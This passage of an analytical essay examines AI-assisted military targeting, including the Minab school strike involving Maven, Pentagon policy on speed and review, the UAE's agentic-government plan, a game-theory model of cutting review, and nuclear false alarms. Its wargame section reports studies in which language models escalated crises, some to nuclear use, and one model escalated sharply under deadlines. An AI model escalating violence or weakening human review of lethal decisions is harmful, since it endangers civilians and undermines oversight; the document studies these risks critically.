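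The Israeli figure of 20 seconds is one officer's memory of his own work, and the American figure of 86 seconds is only the result of dividing one number by another, so they should not be treated as measurements of the same thing.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, two Tomahawk missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. The fullest account of how the school became a target is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials, some of them directly involved in the Pentagon's own inquiry. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's count of 156 dead, 120 of them pupils.

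The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images appear to show that by 2017 walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. One US analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, so the database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff fed this entry into Maven with other potential targets, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

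Accounts differ on which images people saw. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* mentions a New York Times report that targeting officials had used seven-year-old images that did not show the school. Images from about 2019 should have shown the pitch and the walls, so either the images were older than reported or nobody recognised what they showed.

Much less is known about what AI contributed. According to the officials, some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replies that it is not responsible for the data Maven uses or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Someone familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Palantir has since added a function that looks for such faults. The check was therefore possible,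 but adding it later doesn't show that anyone had promised it beforehand.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not show that AI independently chose the school. Maven may have ranked the site highly, or presented an old entry so neatly that nobody questioned it. Or it may have contributed only by helping staff prepare a very long list very quickly. No public evidence yet shows which of these happened, and the officials who blame overreliance on AI are describing a report that nobody outside the government can read.

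People have made very similar mistakes without AI. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had proposed the target based on a faulty map search, and the databases that should have exposed the error did not have the embassy's current address. An intelligence officer raised doubts, but nobody stopped the attack. An outdated database was enough to cause that error and might have been enough in Minab.

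The speed of the planning still mattered because it left people less time to notice mistakes. The Trump administration had a serious military reason to hit many targets at once, because it wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. But even if 1,000 targets had to be hit in a day, planners could have started checking them sooner, or left out a naval compound whose file nobody had recently checked. The officials' account gives no reason why the attack had to include that site.

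Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not review the site either. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for this work by roughly 90 per cent, and Centcom's team from ten people to one. If a review takes half an hour, that one person would have needed about 71 working days to review 1,000 targets, and the old team about seven. The officials say planners had also decided not to involve the team, so even a full team might not have seen the list, and it is unclear whether its review would have caught the error.

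A rule set in advance might have cost less than adding reviewers. The Pentagon could have barred any building from the target list unless someone had confirmed its use from images taken in, say, the past 90 days. Ordinary software could check the dates instantly, without AI. The rule would also exclude some real military sites, so commanders would need the power to make exceptions, recording their name and reason for each one.

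### The inquiry

Admiral Brad Cooper, Centcom's commander, ordered the Pentagon's investigation, which began in March 2026. In May he told Congress that he was committed to transparency. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for months.

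The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump first suggested that Iran was to blame, and in July he said he doubted that anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. They said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment on their report.

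Hegseth's advisers told staff in October that the report would be published after the congressional elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to a congressional committee within 30 days of completing it. The 30 days would never begin if the Pentagon kept calling the investigation unfinished, so a deadline set at a fixed date after the strike would be much harder to avoid.

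Governments can answer faster than this. After the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, President Clinton apologised within days, and the CIA's director publicly explained the chain of errors to Congress less than three months later. But China was a nuclear power with a seat on the UN Security Council, and the parents in Minab have no comparable leverage.

### Early use in Somalia

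Single cases cannot show whether AI makes targeting more or less dangerous overall. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in air wars, tried to find out by comparing US strikes in Somalia before and after the military introduced Maven's image recognition there in December 2017. Shabibi's article for the group appeared in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the version in The Intercept, gives the figures:

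| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum number of deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase corresponds to the larger number of strikes. If the 153 later strikes had killed civilians at the earlier rate, about 60 people would have died. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike, which could be partly due to chance. If 9 of the first 64 strikes and 32 of the next 153 harmed civilians, a rise at least that large in the share of harmful strikes would occur about 12 per cent of the time even with no change in the underlying risk.

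More importantly, other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be unharmed, and the designation loosened that requirement. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes and used private contractors more widely. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the number of deaths per strike.

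AI may have contributed too, since one of Maven's purposes was to find more targets. Even a more accurate system can lead to more civilian deaths if commanders use it to strike more often. To separate the causes, researchers would have to compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules. The Pentagon presumably knows which strikes used Maven, but it rarely discloses this. The Intercept's article therefore acknowledges that outsiders can hardly establish AI's part in the harm.

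The article also says that there is no evidence for advocates' claim that AI made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reply to the advocates, who have better access to data and should produce some. The lack of evidence is weaker support for the claim that AI did harm. Manson's book reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy, and sometimes less than 10 per cent, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. Bot Mutiny notes that these figures may not apply to Somalia, where the models' first training footage came from.

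Palantir told The Intercept and Airwars that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. The article contains no response from the Pentagon.

### What the Pentagon's rules cover

The Pentagon says that people make the decisions. Cooper has said that AI helps staff sift large amounts of information quickly, while humans make the final decisions on what to strike and when. Asked about Minab, a senior administration official said that the United States does not target civilians. Both statements could be true of Minab, because people approved that target and apparently believed it was a military site. Insisting on a human decision would therefore not have saved the children.

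At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, applies to weapons. The version issued in January 2023 requires them to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, once before development and again before use. Some human-supervised defences that protect bases or ships from sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review. The directive does not forbid autonomous weapons or set a minimum time for human judgement.

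Maven needs no such review, because it proposes targets and a person orders the strike. A UN treaty on autonomous weapons, which governments were considering in November 2026, would leave the same gap because, according to The Intercept, it would cover only systems that both select and strike a target. These definitions resemble the EU's rule on solely automated decisions, in that adding an official who approves everything can take a system outside the rule. The Pentagon could close the gap for its own software by requiring the same senior review for any system that proposes targets. That review would include a test of how well officers catch planted errors at wartime speed.

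### Who can answer for a strike

The commander who approves a target is the obvious person to question. The laws of war require those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. But US doctrine is to judge commanders by the information reasonably available when they decided, so a commander who relied on an outdated database may have an excuse. That excuse should count for less if the commander also decided how long staff had to check the target list, or whether specialists in civilian harm would see it. An inquiry that examines only the final approval would miss those choices.

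Analysts and operators had less control. Someone failed to correct the database entry, but the analyst who noticed the changes had recorded them, and whoever kept the two systems separate has more to explain than he does. Punishing the last person to handle the file would make that person what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

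Palantir can cite its Pentagon agreements in its defense. Two people familiar with them told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but also that users often form their own ideas of what such software does. Palantir keeps staff at Centcom's headquarters, so it is well placed to notice when users misunderstand its software. It would be reasonable to require suppliers to list the checks their software does not perform and to show that list to every user.

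Victims of a mistaken strike will find it very hard to get compensation from the company that made the targeting system. In July 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board, after its crew mistook the airliner for a fighter. Relatives sued the US government and the companies behind the ship's Aegis combat system. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both, because American law bars lawsuits over combat activities in wartime and the court extended that protection to the manufacturers.

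That leaves the state to answer for the deaths. In 1996 the United States settled a case that Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice, agreeing to pay US$61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability. The payment came more than seven years after the airliner was shot down, and only because another government had pursued the claim.

Congress can also make the Pentagon answer without waiting for a lawsuit. In a 2026 report required by Congress, the Pentagon accepted that two US strikes in Yemen the year before had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Nothing public links those strikes to AI, but the case shows that regular required reporting can lead to an admission. In September 2026 Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, tried a harsher measure,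 introducing a resolution to impeach Hegseth that cited the Minab strike and the cuts to civilian protection. An impeachment concerns one official's conduct and cannot show what the software did unless the Pentagon releases the records.

### A supplier that set limits

Anthropic's July 2025 contract with the Pentagon restricted the use of its model, Claude, for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the company drop both restrictions and allow "any lawful use", but Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation that requires other military contractors to remove Claude from products they use in their Pentagon work. Trump also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

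The Pentagon has a reasonable case on the principle. Voters can remove a president but not a company's directors, and an armed force cannot easily plan a war around terms that a supplier may interpret differently during the fighting. Anthropic could reply that nobody has to sell a product for every lawful purpose, that the Pentagon accepted these terms when it signed, and that a developer may know better than its customers where a model is unreliable. The designation is harder to defend than the demand, because the government could have let the contract end and bought another model without restricting what other contractors may use.

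Neither restriction would have protected the school in Minab. According to news reports, the military used Claude through Maven in the Iran war, and this apparently breached neither restriction because people approved the targets. A limit such as a minimum review time or a maximum age for intelligence might have helped, but a supplier could hardly enforce one on a classified network.

Anthropic's bargaining power came mainly from being the only supplier of such models on those networks. That advantage is shrinking because SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have also agreed to provide their technology there. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said the Pentagon will never again depend on a single model. By June 2026 Anthropic was challenging the designation in court, with what CSIS calls mixed results. A complete victory would lift the designation but would not oblige the Pentagon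 to accept the restrictions in its contracts with Anthropic or anyone else. Congress could write the restrictions into law, which would bind the Pentagon and every supplier.

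## Speed as an advantage between states

When the Pentagon demanded "any lawful use" of Claude, it was following a strategy that treats speed as the decisive advantage in war. Many officers know that idea from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who taught that fighting is a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Boyd thought that American F-86 pilots in the Korean War beat MiG-15s, which climbed better, partly because the F-86 pilots could see more from the cockpit and switch manoeuvres sooner.

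Suppose one army completes the cycle in 20 minutes and its enemy takes an hour. By the time the slower army acts on what it saw, the faster one has moved three times, so the slower army's orders no longer match the situation. Boyd wanted commanders to exploit this confusion until the enemy could not respond sensibly.

But he attached the most importance to orienting, which means correctly interpreting what one has seen. An army that goes through the cycle quickly but misunderstands the situation makes its mistakes sooner. The officers who approved the school in Minab as a target may have decided quickly, but their database still listed it as a military site.

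### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

In a memo of 9 January 2026 to the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, Secretary Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what the people responsible for it want. The memo does not define the term, so "imperfect alignment" could cover anything from a clumsy chatbot to an agent that ignores its orders.

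Hegseth ordered staff to put the latest commercial models into use within 30 days of public release. He set up seven leading projects, including one to develop agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes, and asked for monthly reports on how fast each is moving. A "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth said in a speech three days later that the Pentagon now treats barriers in areas such as testing and evaluation as "operational risks".

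Slow approval has a drawback, because an old model that mistakes lorries for missile launchers will keep doing so until a better one passes its tests. Thirty days is also long enough for some useful checks. In about a day, twenty analysts could check enough randomly chosen outputs to have a good chance of detecting an error rate of 1 per cent. Testing whether tired officers notice planted mistakes takes longer, and the board could waive such a test unless a law requires it.

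Each project has a single accountable leader, which Robodebt lacked. However, the measures Hegseth ordered cover speed, usage, "mission impact" and the objectivity of models' answers, and don't include a separate count of wrong recommendations. A leader who reports on speed every month has a much stronger reason to move fast than to look for errors. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, warn that competition can make military institutions less tolerant of deep evaluation and debate. The law firm Holland & Knight's advice to contractors, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, predicts that the new contract terms will conflict with common commercial safety guardrails.

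### Chinese writing on "intelligentised" war

Chinese strategists describe war as moving from a mechanised stage to an "informatised" one, which relies on networks and data, and then to an "intelligentised" one, which relies on AI. The Chinese government wrote in its 2019 white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study of Chinese military texts, describes officers who expected combat to become too fast for human minds. They thought commanders might then have to leave many decisions to machines.

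Other Chinese experts have been much less confident. Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found experts worried about poor data, weak networks and systems that commanders could not trust. The Chinese government is also officially more cautious than the country's boldest strategists. In a 2021 paper for UN talks, it wrote that weapons must remain under human control and that people must be able to halt them at any time.

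None of these texts shows how much review Chinese officers give a target. American officials who assume the Chinese do very little may still cut their own review in response, and Chinese officers can read Hegseth's memo and do the same.

### The Emirati plan

Civil governments compete on speed too, mainly for investment and prestige. In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that half of its federal government's sectors, services and operations would run on agentic AI within two years. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, promised "autonomous execution and decision-making" and said the government would assess ministers and agency heads partly on how fast they adopt the new standards.

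The incentives extend to ordinary staff, as the government plans to train 80,000 federal employees and link that training to promotions, appointments and performance evaluations, according to *Al Gergawi* (2026), a report from the state news agency WAM. The same plan would make complex decisions ten times faster and improve their accuracy and quality by 100 per cent. The strategy that the Cabinet approved in November has different targets, which are to cut the time government operations take by at least 50 per cent and to improve the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90 per cent, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026).

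The accuracy targets are unclear. A service that is right in 95 per cent of cases cannot become 90 per cent more accurate, so the government may mean 90 per cent fewer errors. If the error rate fell from 5 to 0.5 per cent while agents made ten times as many decisions, the number of wrong decisions would stay the same.

Most of the working examples come from individual emirates, not the federal government. WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), an overview from late October, includes these:

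- In Abu Dhabi, software renews certain licences and medical appointments without waiting for a request.
- Ajman renewed a trade licence using an AI agent in July. The agent coordinates with the planning department if the business also needs a new tenancy contract.
- Dubai's electricity and water authority says it made 16 of its 21 services AI-enhanced and autonomous in less than 90 days.

The UAE's federal government has announced assistants for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support, as well as a laboratory for testing others. Its general assistant for the public, Mira, is due in March 2027. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that the Cabinet approved FedAI, the shared platform for building and running agents, on 25 November 2026, and that the government announced its first 17 technology partners two days later. Seven months into the two-year plan, the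 federal government was still building much of the system it needs to reach half of its services.

Whether the UAE reaches 50 per cent will depend partly on how it counts. Thirteen of the Dubai authority's 16 services are on the list because they use a system that reconciles payments, which may involve very little decision-making. A self-assessment will help determine whether a federal system counts as agentic, according to Gulf News' *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations*. Mohamed Roushdy, a technology executive quoted in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, thinks the target can be met if it counts services that AI only assists. Agency heads whose careers depend on rapid adoption have a strong incentive to count those services.

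The government has also announced substantial safeguards. Every federal agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs what it does and how it reaches its decisions, and people and AI systems audit the logs continuously. Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, said that about 30 per cent of services are too risky for agents, and that the institution that deploys an agent is responsible for any harm to a citizen (Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*). The logs of an agent's actions should help investigators more than the logs of its reasoning, because a model's written reasoning often leaves out factors that changed its answer.

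Al Olama also said that an agent would cross a "red line" if its decision affected someone's livelihood. Yet Mira will initially focus on issuing and renewing work permits and passports, and on health care and education, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). Foreign workers in the Emirates generally need a permit to earn a living. The government could stay within this limit by letting Mira prepare applications and grant simple renewals while officials decide every refusal.

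A UAE design guide published in August tells agencies to get the customer's approval before acting, hand exceptional cases to an employee, and let the customer object or ask for a correction (Khaleej Times, *UAE launches unified guide for designing government services powered by Agentic AI*, 2026). The newspaper's account mentions no independent tribunal and no deadline for a reply. The UAE's 2021 data protection law lets people object to some automated decisions, but it exempts government bodies.

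The auditors described so far are part of the same government that rewards fast adoption. Accountability in Bovens's sense would need a forum that can question ministers about errors and impose consequences. The Federal National Council, the closest body to a parliament, is only partly elected and has a mainly advisory role. An annual report to the council on each agent's error rate and number of reversed decisions would at least let people outside the Cabinet examine those figures.

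### A model of the race

The table shows the incentive to cut review by giving one state's result, in arbitrary points, for each combination of its own and its rival's choices. Here *c* is the number of points the state loses from the extra errors it makes after cutting review.

| | Rival keeps full review | Rival cuts review |
|---|---|---|
| This state keeps full review | 3 | 1 |
| This state cuts review | 4 − *c* | 2 − *c* |

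If errors carry no penalty, a state does better by cutting review whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival keeps full review, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival cuts. The same is true for the rival, so both cut and get 2, although both would have got 3 by keeping full review. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Al Olama described the same problem when he said that a country is at a disadvantage if it accepts limits and its adversary does not.

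Cutting gains a state one point in each column, so the state loses by cutting only if *c* exceeds 1. Below that value, greater harm doesn't change the choice. If *c* is 0.9, both states still cut, and each ends up with 1.1. A state can therefore know that its errors are serious and still have reason to cut.

Whoever makes the choice also has to bear the harm from mistakes. Suppose mistaken strikes do 1.5 points of harm, of which foreign families bear 1 point and the attacking state bears 0.5. The state will then cut review even though the total harm exceeds the gain. Compensation, public inquiries and penalties for senior officials raise *c* for the people who decide, so accountability can change what a state does during a race as well as what happens afterwards.

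In civil government, cutting review alone probably gains much less than a full point. An investor may prefer a country that issues a licence in an hour to one that takes a month, but is unlikely to care whether it takes an hour or a day. Issuing permits more slowly than Dubai also does not put Oman at risk of military defeat. Even so, Manish Ranjan, an analyst quoted by Computer Weekly, expects other Gulf states to feel pressure to match the Emirati plan.

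### Oversight as an advantage

Hegseth's memo implies that *c* is well below 1 for the United States. A 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, an American defence magazine, argues for counting more of the disadvantages. The essayist thinks legal limits, democratic accountability and independent scrutiny have helped Western countries keep allies and public support for eighty years. A state that drops them to match an authoritarian rival may find more targets but lose the partners it needs.

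Even a lawful strike can be a mistake. The essayist imagines a target who is a commander responsible for many deaths, hiding in a crowded district near an important cultural site and secretly negotiating a ceasefire. A strike would be legal but would almost certainly end the talks, and the target is about to move to an unknown place. A military lawyer can advise on whether the strike is legal, but someone else has to judge whether to carry it out.

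Oversight's contribution to an alliance is difficult to measure. Countries also stay allied because they share enemies, trade or bases, and an ally may object to a war however carefully the attacker reviews its targets. The argument is strongest where allies supply something specific, such as intelligence or an airfield, that they could withhold after a bad strike.

The essayist accepts that existing review cannot keep up with the pace of the strikes on Iran, and wants governments to redesign the review process. AI could find precedents, warn about allies' concerns and act as a "red team" that argues against each proposed target. Governments would also have to agree beforehand which judgements humans would still make.

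In the model, faster review would shrink the advantage of cutting review. Suppose a state that cuts alone gets 3.4 points instead of 4, and its rival gets 1.8 instead of 1. Cutting then gains 0.4 points against a careful rival and 0.2 against a careless one, so losing more than 0.4 points to errors would deter both states. Speeding up review is more practical than asking generals to accept being slow.

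But a red team needs evidence the officers don't have, such as a recent satellite image. If it had read the same outdated database entry as they did, it would have had no reason to question targeting the school in Minab. Officers also need time to read its objections. The essayist acknowledges that questioning a machine's reasoning may use up the time the machine saved, and that officers may trust the system too readily. Armed forces could test the proposal by planting errors in exercises and comparing how many errors officers catch with and without the red team.

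### False nuclear alarms

The cost of an error could be far greater than one wrong target if it started a war between nuclear powers. Three incidents during the Cold War show what officers did with the few minutes they had:

| Date | What the computers showed | Cause | What led officers to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | A large Soviet missile attack on the United States | A training scenario had got into the live American system | Radar and satellite data showed no missiles |
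| June 1980 | Changing numbers of Soviet missiles | A faulty chip worth 46 cents | The numbers made no sense, and the sensors showed nothing |
| September 1983 | Five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union | Sunlight reflected from high clouds | Radar showed nothing, and five missiles seemed too few for a first strike |

In 1983, the Soviet duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction before he could be sure there was one. In the two American cases, officers had already put some forces on alert. Fighters took off in 1979, and bomber crews started their engines in 1980.

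A second source can make a warning far more credible. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, and the warning system always detects an attack but raises a false alarm once in 1,000 days. An alarm is then genuine about 0.1 per cent of the time. If a second, equally reliable system confirms it and the two never share a cause of error, the probability rises to about 50 per cent. In 1979 several command centres saw the same attack on their screens, but their agreement did not confirm it because they had received the same false data.

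Officers have far more reason to believe the same alarm in a crisis, when acting on a false one would do the most damage. If they think the chance of an attack that day is one in a hundred, a single alarm raises their estimate to about 91 per cent.

In all three cases, people compared the alarm with information the faulty system did not provide, and they needed a few minutes to do so. This does not prove that human review would always prevent a nuclear war, since a failure might have left nobody to study it. Petrov also could not have launched missiles himself, because his superiors would have had to decide.

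### Flash war

Two automated systems can also trigger each other. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, discusses the danger of a "flash war" in *Army of None* (2018). The term comes from flash crashes such as the one in May 2010.

A harmless case from 2011 shows how this can happen. Two booksellers on Amazon used programs to price the same textbook about flies. One program set its price slightly below the other's, while the other set its price about 27 per cent above the first's. Each rule made some commercial sense, but together they raised the price to more than $23 million before anyone noticed.

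Suppose two countries' drones answer each attack with one 1.5 times as strong, and each answer takes two seconds. After ten answers, or 20 seconds, the attack is about 58 times as strong as the first shot. If an officer needed five minutes to approve each answer, ten answers would take 50 minutes, long enough for the two governments to telephone each other. If each answer were only 0.8 times as strong as the last, the exchange would fade without anyone intervening.

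How strongly a system may respond therefore matters as much as how fast it responds. Commanders can limit the response through rules of engagement set in advance, for example by letting drones shoot down an incoming missile but not attack the base that launched it. No flash war is known to have happened, and people can escalate a conflict without computers, as European governments did in 1914. But a stock exchange can halt trading for five minutes and cancel the worst trades afterwards, and no institution could do the same for a battle.

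### Wargames with language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested how language models behave in such crises. In each game, one model played all eight countries in an invented world. On each of 14 turns, every country chose from a list of actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers tried five models and three starting situations, including an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models escalated in some games, often by building up arms, and a few games ended in nuclear strikes. The most violent model had not gone through the safety training that companies give models before public release.

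That experiment did not show whether people would have done better. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed on strategy, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices changed considerably with the scenario. Telling the models to simulate pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, which is a good reason not to use such simulations to predict what a particular leader will do.

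*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, tested newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 nuclear crisis games against one another. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, and no model ever chose to surrender. The finding most relevant to speed is that GPT-5.2 was generally restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

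The 95 per cent figure describes what happened in Payne's games, not the chance that an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. The games put the models into severe nuclear confrontations, and a model may behave differently when it can tell it is in a game. The models had learned from many books and articles about nuclear strategy, most of which discuss using the weapons. They had no officials to argue with and no population to protect. Different instructions might have produced different choices, and companies have since replaced these models.

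The experiments are more useful for comparing cases in which only one thing changes. If the same model becomes more aggressive when given a deadline, a defence ministry should find out whether its own system does too. The ministry would have to repeat the test for each new model, and Hegseth's schedule leaves 30 days for this.

### Slowing both sides together

In the model, neither state can safely be the only one to keep full review while *c* is below 1, but the two could agree that both will keep it. In November 2024 presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, not a treaty, and it included no way to check compliance. It also did not cover the software that warns of an attack. Petrov had full control over what he reported, but his screen showed missiles that did not exist.

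In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the subject, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A channel could help one government explain that a drone had malfunctioned. It would be useless in a 20-second exchange unless both sides also limited how strongly their systems may respond before anyone can make a call.

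Talks among larger groups have moved slowly. A UN group in Geneva had until a review conference in November 2026 to agree on elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons. It works by consensus, so one government can block a text. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 156 to 5 in favor of completing that work, with the United States and Russia among the five against. China has proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but few armed forces would want to buy the kind it described in 2022, which, among other things, nobody can switch off.

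Annett argues that the emphasis on decision speed distracts from agreeing on multinational norms. Al Olama suggested in October that countries first set a deadline for agreeing on the most extreme risks, such as autonomous weapons that decide whether to kill, and deal with lesser ones later.

### How anyone could check

Inspectors can use satellite images to count missiles, but they cannot see whether an officer approved a strike. A state could also show them a system that waits for human approval, then remove that step with a software update after they leave.

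A system's response time is some evidence of whether a person considered the decision. If a country's drones always respond within two seconds, no officer can have considered each case. But a ten-minute delay proves very little, because a program can wait ten minutes and then act without human involvement.

Tamper-evident logs could help after an incident. Each state could give the other a daily hash of its targeting records, which would reveal nothing about the targets. If a strike went wrong, the state responsible could disclose the relevant record and prove when an officer had approved the strike and what evidence she had been shown. The other state still could not tell whether she had read the evidence, or whether the state responsible kept a second system without logs.

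A state has less to gain from secretly cutting review if it expects to be caught early. Suppose *c* is 0.5 and each state promises to keep full review only while the other does. A state that secretly cuts review gets 3.5 points a year instead of 3 until its rival notices. Then both cut, and it gets 1.5 points a year. If the rival notices after one year, the cheating state has gained 0.5 points, but it loses 1.5 over the next year compared with full review on both sides. If the rival takes five years to notice, the cheating state has gained 2.5 points, and its losses take 20 months to cancel that out.

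A physical delay is easier to check than a promise about software. If states stored nuclear warheads away from their missiles, crews would need hours to launch, and inspectors or satellites might see them preparing. A false alarm lasting a few minutes could not then start a nuclear war. But an enemy that had secretly kept its own missiles ready might destroy the stored warheads first, so the governments most afraid of a surprise attack would be the least willing to agree to the delay.
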